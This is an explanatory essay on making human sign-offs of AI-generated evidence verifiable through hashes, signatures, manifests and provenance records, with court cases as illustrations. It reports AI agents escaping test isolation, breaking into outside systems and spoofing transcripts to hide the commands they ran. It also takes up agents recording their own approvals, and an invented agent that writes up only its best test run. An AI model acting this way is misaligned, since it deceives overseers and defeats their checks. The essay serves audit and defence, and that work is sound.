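# Proving what a human reviewer saw before approving AI-generated evidence

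## What a sign-off on AI-generated evidence is and how its record can be falsified

A sign-off is a named person's formal acceptance of a document or proposal, which an organisation then acts on. An engineer signs off a code change before it goes live, a police officer signs a report before it enters the case file, and a safety lead signs off an evaluation before a company releases a product. AI systems now write much of what these people sign. AI-generated evidence is material that an AI system produced and that a person relies on to make a decision. Signing off this evidence is called ratification, and it leaves an approval record of who approved what, when and under which authority.

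Approval records are easy to keep but usually contain little detail. In a European Commission forum thread, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026) describes a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Phiri asks whether the organisation could show, six months later, what the clinician saw, which model version produced the recommendation, and whether the clinician could still intervene. Phiri's impression, which is not based on a survey, is that many organisations can produce a record of the override but far fewer can show the circumstances in which it was made. Royce Priem replied that what the clinician saw exists only at the moment of the decision, so later paperwork cannot recover it unless something captures it then.

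### An illustrative release

In this invented case, a company (the operator) has an AI agent test a new model for dangerous behaviour. The agent is a language model that uses software tools and works through many steps by itself. It finishes its safety evaluation report, which records three failed tests, at 14:02. At 14:09 the company's review software freezes the evidence view, which is the selection and layout of the evidence that the reviewer will get. This view contains a short summary, a table of results and links to the full transcripts. The reviewer opens it at 14:10 and approves at 14:25. The company releases the model at 15:00.

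Suppose an investigator asks what the reviewer saw six months after the sign-off. The company hands over a folder containing the report, a copy of the view and an approval record, with all the timestamps in the right order. The consistent timestamps are weak evidence, because one person with access to the folder could have made them match last week.

The folder could misrepresent what the reviewer saw in several ways. Someone may have written or improved the report after 14:25. For example, some tests may still have been running at 14:02, and a colleague may have filled the gaps before archiving the file. Even if the colleague meant no harm, the archived file would be more complete than the one the reviewer had. The folder may also hold the final version when the reviewer's browser loaded an earlier one, or a summary without the table of failures.

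Omission falsifies the record before the reviewer signs off at 14:02. The agent may have run the tests five times and written up only the best run. The report in the folder can then be exactly what the reviewer read, with no changes since, and still omit the other four runs.

Backdating gives an approval an earlier time than the real one. For example, the company released the model at 15:00 without approval, the reviewer clicked the button at 17:40, and someone set the recorded time to 14:25. In the most thorough falsification, someone replaces the original folder with a newly generated report, view and approval record, all with suitable timestamps.

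*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) lists similar threats to the records of AI agents, including altered or deleted logs, spoofed records of what an agent did, and unclear human approvals. It also lists a mismatch between the action a person approved and the action the system executed. In the release case, this would mean that the reviewer approved a report on one build of the model but the company shipped another.

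### Who could falsify the record

| Falsification | Operator | Reviewer | AI agent | Outside attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report written or improved after 14:25 | Yes, through the file store | Only with permission to edit the file | Yes, if it can still edit the file | After breaking into the file store |
| Another version shown | Yes, through the review software | No, but can later allege it | Yes, if it assembles the view | After breaking into the review software |
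| Unfavourable results left out | Yes, by choosing what the report covers | No | Yes, by choosing what to write up | Only by reaching the test results before 14:02 |
| Approval backdated | Yes, through the clock and the database | Yes, where the software accepts a time that the reviewer enters | Only if it writes the approval record | With a stolen account or signing key |
| Whole record regenerated | Yes | No | Yes, with broad access to the company's systems | Only with broad access to the company's systems |

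The operator has by far the most power to falsify the record, because it runs the servers, sets the clock, manages the accounts and often stores the signing keys. It also has the most to lose from an accurate record. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026), a draft specification, starts from the premise that the party under scrutiny writes the ordinary logs and can silently edit them.

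A reviewer controls little beyond an account, perhaps a signing key, and their own testimony. The testimony matters because a reviewer who approved carelessly has a reason to say later that the screen showed something else, or that the approval never took place. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) includes a sample approval record and names later denial or alteration of the approval as the threat.

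The AI agent controls the content of the report and whatever else the operator lets it write, which may include the approval record. Zhao et al. (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, observe that agents often record their own approvals. In their constructed example, a firm states that a person approves every external email. Its agent sends an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, and the agent's log contains that confirmation under an employee's name. But the authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no permission on file that covers the email. Zhao et al. conclude that the agent's log shows only that the chat window logged a confirmation under that account. Similarly, if the only trace of the 14:25 approval is a line that the evaluating agent wrote, the investigator can establish only that an approval was logged.

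An outside attacker has to steal this access. A stolen reviewer account lets the attacker approve a release, but rewriting the whole folder requires nearly as much access as the operator has.

### Why a plausible reconstruction is cheap

Forging a complete folder used to take a lot of work. The forger had to write hundreds of pages of transcripts, invent log entries with consistent times, and imitate the habits of whoever had supposedly done the work. Investigators could therefore treat detail and consistency as signs that a record was genuine.

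A language model can produce both in minutes. The operator may not need to imitate anyone, since the agent that wrote the first report can write another in the same template and vocabulary, this time with information about what went wrong after the release. Some reconstructions will be innocent, such as when an employee who cannot find the original reruns the evaluation and files the result. The new report looks right and its numbers may be close to the original ones, but the reviewer never saw it.

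Agents have also falsified records without anyone asking them to. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brömme recounts that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with the evaluation organisation METR, found that the agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had solved the task. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained successful spoofing, all of it small-scale.

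By then, METR had collected 44 cases in which large AI companies' agents had invented results, escaped from a test environment or done something their users did not want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count does not separate faked results from other misbehaviour. The spoofing at OpenAI involved transcripts rather than human approvals, but safety reports rely on material like transcripts.

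### Hash functions and digital signatures

Two cryptographic tools make forgery harder. The first is a hash function, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as a function that maps a message of any length to a short output of fixed length, called the digest. The common function SHA-256 always gives 64 characters, whether the input is one letter or a thousand pages. If a file contains only the character 3, for the three failed tests, its SHA-256 digest begins 4e074085. Changing the 3 to a 1 gives a digest that begins 6b86b273. The two digests have no visible relation, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the first file's digest.

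At 14:09 the review software saves the report as a fixed sequence of bytes, called an evidence artifact, and computes its digest. Six months later the investigator computes the digest of the file in the folder and compares the two. If they match, the file has the same bytes as the one saved at 14:09. Brömme cautions that a match does not establish who wrote the file, whether anyone had the authority to approve it, or whether its content is true. The original digest must also be kept where a forger could not reach it, because an operator who keeps the report and its digest in one folder can replace both in a few seconds.

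Hash functions can also become insecure over time. Researchers learned to produce collisions for SHA-1, an older hash function, by creating two different files with the same digest. An operator could use this method to prepare an accurate report and a flattering one that share a digest, show the reviewer either, and later produce the other as the approved version. NIST barred SHA-1 from digital signatures at the end of 2013 and plans to retire its last uses by the end of 2030. NIST still approves SHA-256.

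A digital signature ties a digest to the holder of a key. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. A toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, fits on one line. The reviewer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a digest of 4, the reviewer's software raises 4 to the power 7 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16:

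4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16

The signature is 16. Anyone can check it with the public numbers 3 and 33, because 16³ = 4,096 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, and 4 is the digest. If somebody swaps in a report whose digest is 5, the check fails because it still gives 4. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the secret 7, so real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more.

As Sahu stresses, a valid signature shows only that the holder of the private key signed these bytes. The holder might be the reviewer, a thief with the reviewer's laptop, or the operator, if the operator stores its employees' keys on its own server.

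All this assumes that nobody can compute the private key from the public one, which became doubtful in December 2026. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed that researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but withheld the methods. The US National Security Agency urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of schemes based on different mathematics. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the agency's list of algorithms to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had believed. That would include Ed25519, the signature scheme in Sahu's format. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred the alternatives the new advisory recommends.

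If Valsorda is right, approval records are vulnerable to backdating. Anyone who can derive the reviewer's private key can sign an approval today and date it six months back, and the signature will pass every check. The examples Valsorda quotes from the advisory include no hash function, so digests look safer than signatures for now. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards, which include a replacement signature scheme.

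### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

Both tools reveal changes to a file but don't prevent them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls a record tamper-evident if anyone checking it can detect any alteration made after sealing. A tamper-proof record would be one that nobody could alter, which is rarely true of a file on a computer that somebody administers.

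Sahu warns implementers against confusing the two. According to the draft, a seal does not prevent whoever holds the signing key from writing a well-formed log of events that never happened, and the times in the log are only readings of the signer's own clock. Other mechanisms, such as timestamp tokens and hash chains, address parts of this problem. A timestamp token is an outside authority's signed statement that a digest existed at a given time. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the digest of the previous entry.

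A seal also cannot reveal tampering or omissions that happened before it was applied. Brömme describes a compromised system that suppresses the real communication and seals a harmless substitute, which then passes every later check. Selective reporting goes undetected for the same reason, since the digest from 14:09 will match a report that left out four of the five test runs. Zhao et al. prove a related limit, that a record written only by the audited party is not enough to establish that nothing is missing from it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) builds on this result.

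The investigator needs to know whether anyone can check, without trusting the operator, the reviewer or the agent, that these exact files existed before 14:25, that the review software presented them to the reviewer in this form, that this reviewer approved them, and that nobody assembled or altered any of it afterwards. Whether the report was correct is a separate question. So is what the reviewer made of it, which, according to Zhao et al., cannot be established even when every record has survived.

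## What an approval proves and what a provenance record proves

The investigator in the release case needs two records that organisations often merge. An approval record documents the decision, and a provenance record documents how the report was produced, including its inputs, the model version, the tools and any edits. A database line such as "safety evaluation approved, 14:25" can be mistaken for both, but it contains only part of an approval record and no provenance.

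For the release, the two records would contain roughly the following.

| Field | Approval record | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|
| File | Digests of the view frozen at 14:09 and of the report behind it | Digest of the report finished at 14:02 |
| Person or system | The reviewer's account and signing key | The evaluating agent, its model version and its tools |
| Time | Decision at 14:25 | Start and end of every test run |
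| Authority | The reviewer's role and the release policy in force | Only the agent's permission to run tests |
| Inputs | None | The tested build, the test set and the settings |
| Outcome | Permission to release a named build | Three failed tests, and the number of runs |
| Edits | None | Every later version and who made it |
| Usual writer | The review software | The evaluation platform |

If the approval record and the provenance record both contain the report's digest, the investigator can trace the 14:25 decision back to particular test runs. If the approval record contains only the report's title, the investigator has to rely on someone's word that both records refer to the same report.

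Either record can be valid when the other is missing. Suppose the reviewer was authorized to approve the release and signed with their own key, but the company kept no record of how the agent produced the report. The approval is valid, but the investigator cannot find out which build the agent tested, or whether it ran the tests once or five times.

Suppose that the evaluation platform logged all five runs and every digest matches, but the person who clicked "approve" was a contractor who was authorized to approve test reports but not releases. The report's history is complete, but nobody with the authority to release the model approved it. More provenance would not help, because that authority comes from the company's rules, not from the file.

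When authority is delegated, a job title isn't enough to check it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes authority as a chain of delegations in which the person or agent at the end holds only the unexpired permissions common to every link. Suppose a director who may approve any release lets the safety lead approve releases until 30 June, and the safety lead lets a deputy approve releases of internal models. The deputy may then approve only releases of internal models, and only until 30 June. To check the deputy's approval, the investigator needs the whole chain as it stood at 14:25.

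### Seven claims in one sign-off

"Reviewed and approved" can imply at least seven things about the evidence, each of which needs its own support.

| Claim | Record that could support it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| It existed before the decision | A timestamp token for its digest | Whether the reviewer ever received it |
| Nobody altered it | A matching digest kept out of the operator's reach | Changes made before the software computed the digest |
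| The system delivered it to the reviewer | A delivery log, ideally matched with a separate gateway's log | Whether the reviewer opened it |
| The screen displayed it | A display binding, which links the approved content to what the software says it showed | Whether the software reported accurately |
| The reviewer read it | A trace of scrolling and time spent, as indirect evidence | Whether the reviewer was paying attention |
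| The reviewer understood it | No log; written reasons or answers to questions help a little | Most of the claim |
| Someone entitled to accept it did so | A signed approval containing the digest, plus proof of authority at that time | Whether that person had read it |

The top claim can be true even when those in the middle are false, as in a criminal appeal in New Mexico. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that attorney Stephen Aarons signed and filed a brief written with ChatGPT that contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist and false testimony attributed to real people. Aarons was entitled to sign, and nobody disputed the signature. He admitted to the court that he had verified neither the facts nor the legal authorities beforehand. The court fined him $5,000 and referred him to the state's Disciplinary Board.

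### The external-email case

The firm whose agent emailed a press address is a teaching case. Zhao et al. ran no agent, so the case demonstrates a method but doesn't measure how well it works. Whether the firm's statement, "a person approves every external email", holds up depends on whether each logged click was a real authorization.

An auditor cannot check that statement because it specifies no policy, period or records. Zhao et al. rewrite it to require that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 comply with version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires a grant, which is a permission from the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's digest, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email went out.

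The agent logs what it sends, the authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs every delivery and computes its own digest of each attachment. The auditor finds the claim contradicted if these records establish even one violation, and supported if they show that they include every email in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

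Zhao et al. then vary the evidence through five states:

1. The auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step. A configuration does not record any emails, so the claim about March is undecidable.
2. All three logs agree about one email. The server logged a person's approval of the grant at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and digest throughout. This email complied. The claim about March still needs the same match for every other delivery.
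3. The email to the press address has only the chat confirmation and no grant, and the server's log is complete for the relevant period. This one email contradicts the claim about the whole month.
4. The agent's entry for another email names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. Zhao et al. would report the lost log as a separate failure.
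5. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, passes every check, and lists three emails. The gateway delivered four. The verdict on the fourth is undecidable, since people share the account and one of them may have sent it.

The fifth state also shows that an intact log can be incomplete. For sign-offs, the third state matters most. Unlike the chat confirmation, a grant comes from a system outside the agent's control, exists before the action, and covers one recipient and particular files. If the agent swaps the attachment after the click, the confirmation looks the same, but the grant no longer matches what the gateway delivered. The equivalent for the release would be an approval containing the digests of both the report and the build, so it could not cover a different build.

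Current guidance does not always require this much. Zhao et al. cite a draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, stating that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". But the draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action without details such as the recipient, so a log entry amounting to "send email, approved" could meet the minimum. Zhao et al. suggest adding the details, but they do not want a prompt for every email, because constant prompts may encourage people to accept whatever the machine proposes. P-7 lets one grant cover several documents for one recipient.

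The method is weaker against a dishonest company than against a dishonest agent. In the case, the firm's identity team supplies the grant log and its IT department the gateway log. Zhao et al. assume that these logs are accurate and that the agent's team cannot alter them. They also assume that an approval under a signed-in account came from the account's holder, so they don't cover stolen accounts. In the release case, the operator employs all of these teams, so the investigator needs at least one record from outside the company.

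### How software supply chains separate the two

Software developers already treat build provenance and code review separately. Someone who installs a program may want to know both that it came from the published source code and that a second person checked that code, since the first can be true without the second.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard for such evidence. Its build provenance records the finished program's digest, the identity of the system that built it, and the source version and settings used. The lowest build level requires only that the provenance exist. The next level requires a hosted build platform to sign it. The third also requires the platform to keep its signing key away from the build job, so that a malicious job cannot forge its own provenance. The equivalent for the safety evaluation would be a platform that writes the provenance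 record and signs it with a key that the evaluating agent cannot reach.

None of these levels requires anyone to have read the code. A program with a backdoor can reach the third build level, with provenance that correctly traces the backdoor to the source. SLSA covers review in a separate source track, added in version 1.2. The track's highest level requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, the line of code from which a project makes its releases.

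The in-toto framework can combine both kinds of evidence. A project owner signs a layout, which lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each one, and the files that must pass between them. Whoever carries out a step signs a record, called a link, that contains the digests of the step's input and output files. For the release, the layout could have three steps: evaluate, approve and release.

In the hash example, the report is a single character, and the digest for three failed tests begins 4e074085. The evaluation platform signs a link that records this digest as its output. The approval link must record the same digest as its input and carry the reviewer's signature. If the reviewer approved a version with one failed test, the input digest begins 6b86b273 and verification fails. Verification also fails if the contractor signs the approval link, because the layout does not list the contractor's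 key for that step.

Like any signature, the approval link cannot prove that the reviewer opened the file. The operator also signs the layout, so it could write a new layout and matching links after the release unless an outside party holds a copy of the original.

### Approvals that later edits make stale

An approval can become misleading if the work changes after the reviewer gives it. On GitHub, the largest code host, a developer can add code to a proposed change after a colleague approves it and before merging it into the project. GitHub stores the exact version that the colleague reviewed, but by default the approval still counts after the new code is added. A project can turn on a setting that dismisses stale approvals, or one that requires someone other than the person who made the latest addition to approve it. Without such a setting, a developer can get a harmless change approved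 and then add different code before merging.

In Gerrit, another code review system, an approval instead applies to one version of a change and lapses when a new version arrives, unless the project has written a rule that carries it over. A common rule keeps the approval when only the description of the change is different.

If a strict rule sends the evaluation report back to the reviewer for every corrected typo, the reviewer will probably start approving without looking. A carry-over rule avoids this, but someone has to decide which edits are harmless. The size of an edit is a poor guide, because correcting a page number and changing the number of failed tests from 3 to 1 can both be single-character edits.

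In the release case, suppose a colleague tidies the report at 14:40, after the 14:25 approval and before the release. If the approval record contains the digest from 14:09, it clearly won't match the edited file, and the company can ask for a new approval. If the record contains only the title, the approval appears to cover a file that did not exist until 14:40.

### A dispute over which draft was final

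Courts have had to settle this kind of question without digests. In Coomer v. Lindell, a 2025 defamation case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, lawyers for MyPillow chief executive Mike Lindell filed a brief in which Judge Nina Wang found nearly 30 defective citations, some to cases that do not exist. One of the lawyers, Christopher Kachouroff, admitted using generative AI. He said that his co-counsel had mistakenly filed an early draft instead of a final version that they "had carefully cite-checked and edited", the ABA Journal reported. In their response, summarised by the AI Incident Database, the lawyers said they noticed the mix-up only when the judge questioned them 55 days later.

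The dispute was over whether a checked version had existed at the time, not over which file the court had received. The lawyers had no record of that version kept by anyone else. Wang examined Word drafts and an email about final edits. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the supposedly final version also had substantive errors, including some that were not in the filed brief. TribLive reported that the version's timestamps did not fit Kachouroff's account either. Wang rejected the explanation, citing "contradictory statements and the lack of corroborating evidence".

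Wang ordered Kachouroff and his firm to pay $3,000 and his co-counsel, Jennifer DeMaster, to pay another $3,000. The Gazette (2026) reported that in an order the following March, Wang again addressed the explanation that the wrong draft had been filed, and wrote that the court could not ignore recurring conduct just because the trial was over.

An approval record made before filing, with the digest of the checked version and a copy held elsewhere, would have settled much of this. If the digest had matched the filed brief, it would have shown that the lawyers approved the defective text. If it had matched the other version, their story of a mix-up would have been credible, though a mix-up would not have excused the errors in the version they said they had checked.

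### Whether a signed approval is enough

A sceptic could reply that this record-keeping misses the purpose of a signature, which is to make somebody answerable. A lawyer who signs a brief takes responsibility for every line, whoever or whatever wrote it, and the risk of punishment gives the lawyer a reason to check. Keeping more records costs money and may expose private drafts, and the records still cannot prove that anyone read the document.

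The sceptic is largely right about assigning responsibility. The New Mexico court did not need a log of Aarons's screen to punish him. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. One of them, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge fined only the other two. Responsibility was clear without a record of who had reviewed what, although the judge considered more than responsibility when setting the penalties.

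The signature was much less useful for finding out what had happened. In U.S. v. Farris, a drug-trafficking appeal that the federal Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, a court-appointed lawyer named Howe filed two briefs. *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) recounts that the judges' first clue that AI had written them was a file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", left over from Westlaw's AI tool. The court then had to order Howe to explain who wrote the briefs, whether AI was involved and how anyone had checked the citations. Howe answered that a staff member had uploaded court documents to the tool to create a first draft of the main brief, and that he had then worked in the same file. A provenance record would have contained most of this from the start.

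In these courts, the errors came to light even though the signatures were genuine, because anyone with a legal database can discover that a cited case does not exist. The investigator has no public database for checking a safety evaluation. If the agent left out four of its five runs, the omission may be visible only in the company's own files. A signed approval identifies someone the investigator can question, but that person may know no more about the missing runs than the report contains.

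## Fixing the evidence as hashed files

An investigator can find the missing runs only if the company saved them before anyone had a reason to discard them. To save them properly, the company captures the files, puts structured data into an agreed form, hashes each file, lists the digests in a manifest, and stores everything where later edits can be detected.

Saving evidence works best close to where it is produced. If the evaluation platform saves each run's output as the run ends, the agent cannot choose which runs are kept. The review software adds the report and the evidence view at 14:09. It also has to save the transcripts, because the view only links to them. A digest of the view covers the transcripts' web addresses but not their contents, so a colleague could replace the transcript at an address without changing the digest.

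### A manifest for the release

A manifest is a list of the evidence files with their digests. Suppose the agent ran the tests five times and wrote up only run 4. The manifest could then look like this, with invented digests cut to four characters:

| File | Contents | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| runs 1 to 5 | Raw results and transcripts, one file per run | a71c, 03fe, 9d20, 5be8, c614 |
| prompts | The test prompts and the evaluating agent's instructions | 27e0 |
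| versions | The tested build, the agent's model version, the tools and settings | b84a |
| report | The full report finished at 14:02 | 51d3 |
| summary | The AI's short summary of the report | e60b |
| view | The selection and layout frozen at 14:09 | 0a97 |
| left-out | Runs 1, 2, 3 and 5, which the report omits, with the agent's reason; 12 transcripts withheld from the reviewer as hazardous | c352 |

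The software then hashes the manifest, which gives, say, 7b2e. An approval record that contains this digest covers every file in the list. If someone rewrites the summary at 14:40 and puts its new digest in the manifest, the manifest no longer hashes to 7b2e. For very long lists, the software can combine digests in pairs to form a Merkle tree, which lets an investigator check one file without the others.

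The left-out list is the weakest entry because the company's own software writes it, so it cannot prove that there was no sixth run. But it commits the company to a statement that other records, such as the bill for computing time, may later contradict.

*Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (Yamakawa, 2026), a draft specification for audit trails, also requires every logged attempt to have exactly one logged outcome, which can be a success, a refusal or an error. Five logged attempts with only one logged outcome would fail this check. The check cannot detect a run that the platform never logged at all, although Yamakawa presents the rule as a guarantee against selective logging.

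The company can name each stored file by its digest, much as the version-control system Git does. An edited file then gets a new name and cannot silently replace the old one. The summary from 14:40 would get its own manifest, and the manifest from 14:09 would stay unchanged. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, handles late approvals in the same way. If a person approves an action after the agent attempted it, the approval enters the log as a new signed record and the old entry remains.

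### Why two systems hash the same content differently

A file that nobody touches needs no special treatment, since the investigator can hash the same bytes again. The trouble starts when software rebuilds the content. Suppose the company loads the test results into a database and later exports them. PostgreSQL's jsonb format, for instance, discards spaces and the original order of the keys. The saved file might have read

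`{"failed":3,"build":"r7"}`

and the export, after passing through another program, might read

`{"build": "r7", "failed": 3.0}`

Both lines record three failed tests for build r7, but their digests differ completely. An investigator with only the digests cannot tell this harmless change from tampering.

Canonicalization means converting content to one agreed form before hashing it. RFC 8785 is a published scheme for JSON, the text format used above, and it turns both lines into `{"build":"r7","failed":3}`. CBOR is a binary format for similar data, and its specification, RFC 8949, includes rules for a deterministic encoding. The two schemes treat some cases differently:

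| Difference | RFC 8785 | Deterministic CBOR |
|---|---|---|
| Keys in another order | Sorts them by their UTF-16 text codes | Sorts them by their encoded bytes |
| 3 or 3.0 | Writes 3 for both | Keeps them apart unless the application adds a rule |
| The integer 9007199254740993 | Software that reads it as an ordinary JSON number rounds it to 9007199254740992 | Keeps it exactly |
| é as one character, or as e plus an accent | Leaves them different | Leaves them different |

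Rounding is the most dangerous of these because it makes different content look identical. Two test runs whose ID numbers end in 992 and 993 could get the same canonical form and therefore the same digest. Yamakawa recommends storing exact values, such as amounts of money, as text. Sahu suggests text or whole numbers in a small unit, such as cents.

Neither scheme converts the two Unicode encodings of é to a single form, although both look the same on screen. If a reviewer's name contains that letter, the company has to choose one encoding before it hashes anything.

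Both sides must also follow the same scheme exactly. Sahu sorts some keys by Unicode number, which can give a different order from RFC 8785 when the keys contain emoji. Yamakawa's draft is inconsistent about which fields to remove from an event before hashing. Its definition of the hash input removes three, including the name of the signature algorithm, but its detailed instructions remove only two and keep that name. Programmers who followed different passages would get different digests for every event.

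Sahu's hash chain avoids the problem by hashing each log line exactly as the software wrote it. Anyone checking the log must hash the line without reformatting it. The same approach suits most evidence files. The company can store and hash the original bytes, and use canonicalization only for data that a system has to rebuild.

### Values that are easy to guess

A digest conceals a long report but not a short answer. Suppose the company gives an outside party the digest of the number of failed tests and wants to keep the number itself private. Anyone who sees the digest, which begins 4e074085, can hash the likely answers:

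| Guess | SHA-256 digest begins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5feceb66 |
| 1 | 6b86b273 |
| 2 | d4735e3a |
| 3 | 4e074085 |

The fourth guess matches. A field that contains only "pass" or "fail" takes at most two guesses.

A salted commitment prevents this. The software draws a long random number, called a salt, and hashes it together with the value:

commitment = SHA-256(salt followed by "fail")

The company hands over the commitment and keeps the salt. To open the commitment later, it reveals the salt and the word "fail", so anyone can repeat the calculation. Until then, an outsider would have to guess both the word and the salt, and a 256-bit salt has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The company cannot switch to "pass" because it would need another salt that gives the same digest. Racioppi's design uses such commitments to keep personal data out of the log while allowing later disclosure.

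Yamakawa requires salts of at least 256 bits, stored apart from the hashed data, but assigns only one salt to each customer organisation. This is too few for pass/fail values, because every "fail" in an organisation then has the same digest, and anyone who learns the result of one test learns the results of all the others. Using a fresh salt for each value prevents this but requires storing more salts. If the company loses a salt, it can no longer prove what the commitment contained.

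For guessable values such as lawyers' registration numbers, Yamakawa also requires HMAC, a way of hashing with a secret key, in case the salt leaks. But this scheme uses the salt as the key, so someone who steals the salt can still test guesses by running them through HMAC.

### Fixed-size evidence records

The length of a log entry can reveal a value that a digest conceals. In a hospital's log, for example, a long entry may indicate a scan or extensive clinical notes. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proposes records that are all the same length, whatever they describe.

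Each record has a fixed number of fields, each a digest of one aspect of an event, such as its inputs, its outputs, the model version or the policy in force. The software signs all the fields together. Kao, who works at a company that builds such systems, reports that 8 to 12 fields are often sufficient. Twelve 32-byte digests and a 64-byte signature take 448 bytes, however long the evaluation's output is.

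Kao proves that one record cannot pass as evidence for two different events unless someone finds a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same digest. Every field in the record would have to match both events, and Kao requires different events to have different inputs for at least one field, so that field would contain a collision. With 12 fields, a forger's chance of success is at most 12 times the chance of finding a collision. Kao also proves that nobody without the signing key can forge a new record, but the operator may well hold that key.

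On artificial test data, creating a record took 28.4 microseconds on one processor thread and an average of 5.7 microseconds on 16 cores. Checking a record took 6.1 microseconds on the processor and 2.5 on a graphics chip. The 16 cores handled only eight times as many records per second as one thread, though Kao calls the gain from extra cores nearly linear. Real evidence may take longer, since hashing time grows with a transcript's length.

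Even if the actual processing times were a thousand times longer, they would not matter for a decision that takes a reviewer 15 minutes. Storage is the larger burden because checking a record requires the original event. A fixed length also does not protect guessable values. Kao leaves the contents of each field to the system's designer, and a "pass" or "fail" hashed without a salt is as easy to guess here as in any other system.

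### Files built to share a digest

To show that MD5, an older hash function, was unsafe, the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger prepared twelve PDF files, each naming a different winner of the 2008 US presidential election and all with the same MD5 digest. In November 2007, they published the digest and announced that they had predicted the winner. After the election, they could have produced the file with the right name as apparent proof of their prediction, but they explained the trick themselves.

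Like SHA-256, MD5 reads a file in blocks and updates an internal state after each block. The researchers took files with different beginnings and calculated filler that brought the files to the same state. The files had identical endings after that point, so their digests matched. They put the filler in parts of the PDF that do not appear on the page, so each file looked like an ordinary document.

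An operator who wanted to swap reports in this way would have to create both reports before publishing the digest, because nobody has a practical way to make a new file with the same MD5 digest as an honestly made file.

John Kelsey and Tadayoshi Kohno described a more ambitious attack in 2006, in which the forger publishes the digest first and writes the document later. The forger starts with a large number of internal states, 2ᵏ, and searches for blocks that merge them in pairs until one state remains. If k is 3, eight states become four, then two, then one. The forger publishes the digest that the last state produces. After the event, the forger writes the "prediction" and tries filler blocks until one produces any of the 2ᵏ starting states. The forger then appends the merging blocks found earlier, which lead from that state to the published digest.

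With this attack, a company could publish a digest at 14:09, release the model, and write the safety report after an accident. SHA-256 makes it far too expensive. The cheapest version uses a k of about 84:

Merging the states: 2^((256 + 84)/2 + 2) = 2¹⁷² steps

Finding the filler: 2^(256 − 84) = 2¹⁷² steps

Finding a collision, meaning any two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, would take about 2¹²⁸ hashes by brute force. At 10²¹ hashes a second, roughly the rate of the whole Bitcoin network in 2025, that is about 11 billion years. Faster attacks exist for weakened versions. In 2024, Yingxin Li and colleagues produced a collision for SHA-256 reduced from 64 steps to 31.

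No one has proved that there is no shortcut for attacking the full function, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 are a reason for caution. With little effort, a company can add a second digest to every line of the manifest, using a differently built function such as SHA3-256. A forger would then need two files that collide under both functions.

### When only the digest is left

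A digest cannot restore a lost file. If the company deletes the output of run 4, an investigator who has the file's digest can recognise a surviving copy, but without one cannot work out what the file contained. A dishonest company may prefer to delete the file, because it can then describe it as harmless and nobody can check.

Yamakawa allows companies to delete sensitive content in stages. At first, the company keeps everything encrypted. It may then delete the originals while an independent custodian holds a key that can restore them from encrypted backups. In the last stage, only the digests remain. A court order or an investigation freezes the process but cannot restore content that has already reached the last stage. For that content, the company can show at most that it followed a documented procedure when deleting it. The lowest of the draft's three conformance levels requires only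 six months of retention, which would end just as the investigator in the release case arrives.

### What Draft One kept of its first drafts

Police departments in the United States have had a simpler version of this problem, because they had neither the file nor a digest of it. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation based on public records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One saved neither the AI's first draft nor any later version, so the draft was lost once an officer copied the text into another system and closed the window.

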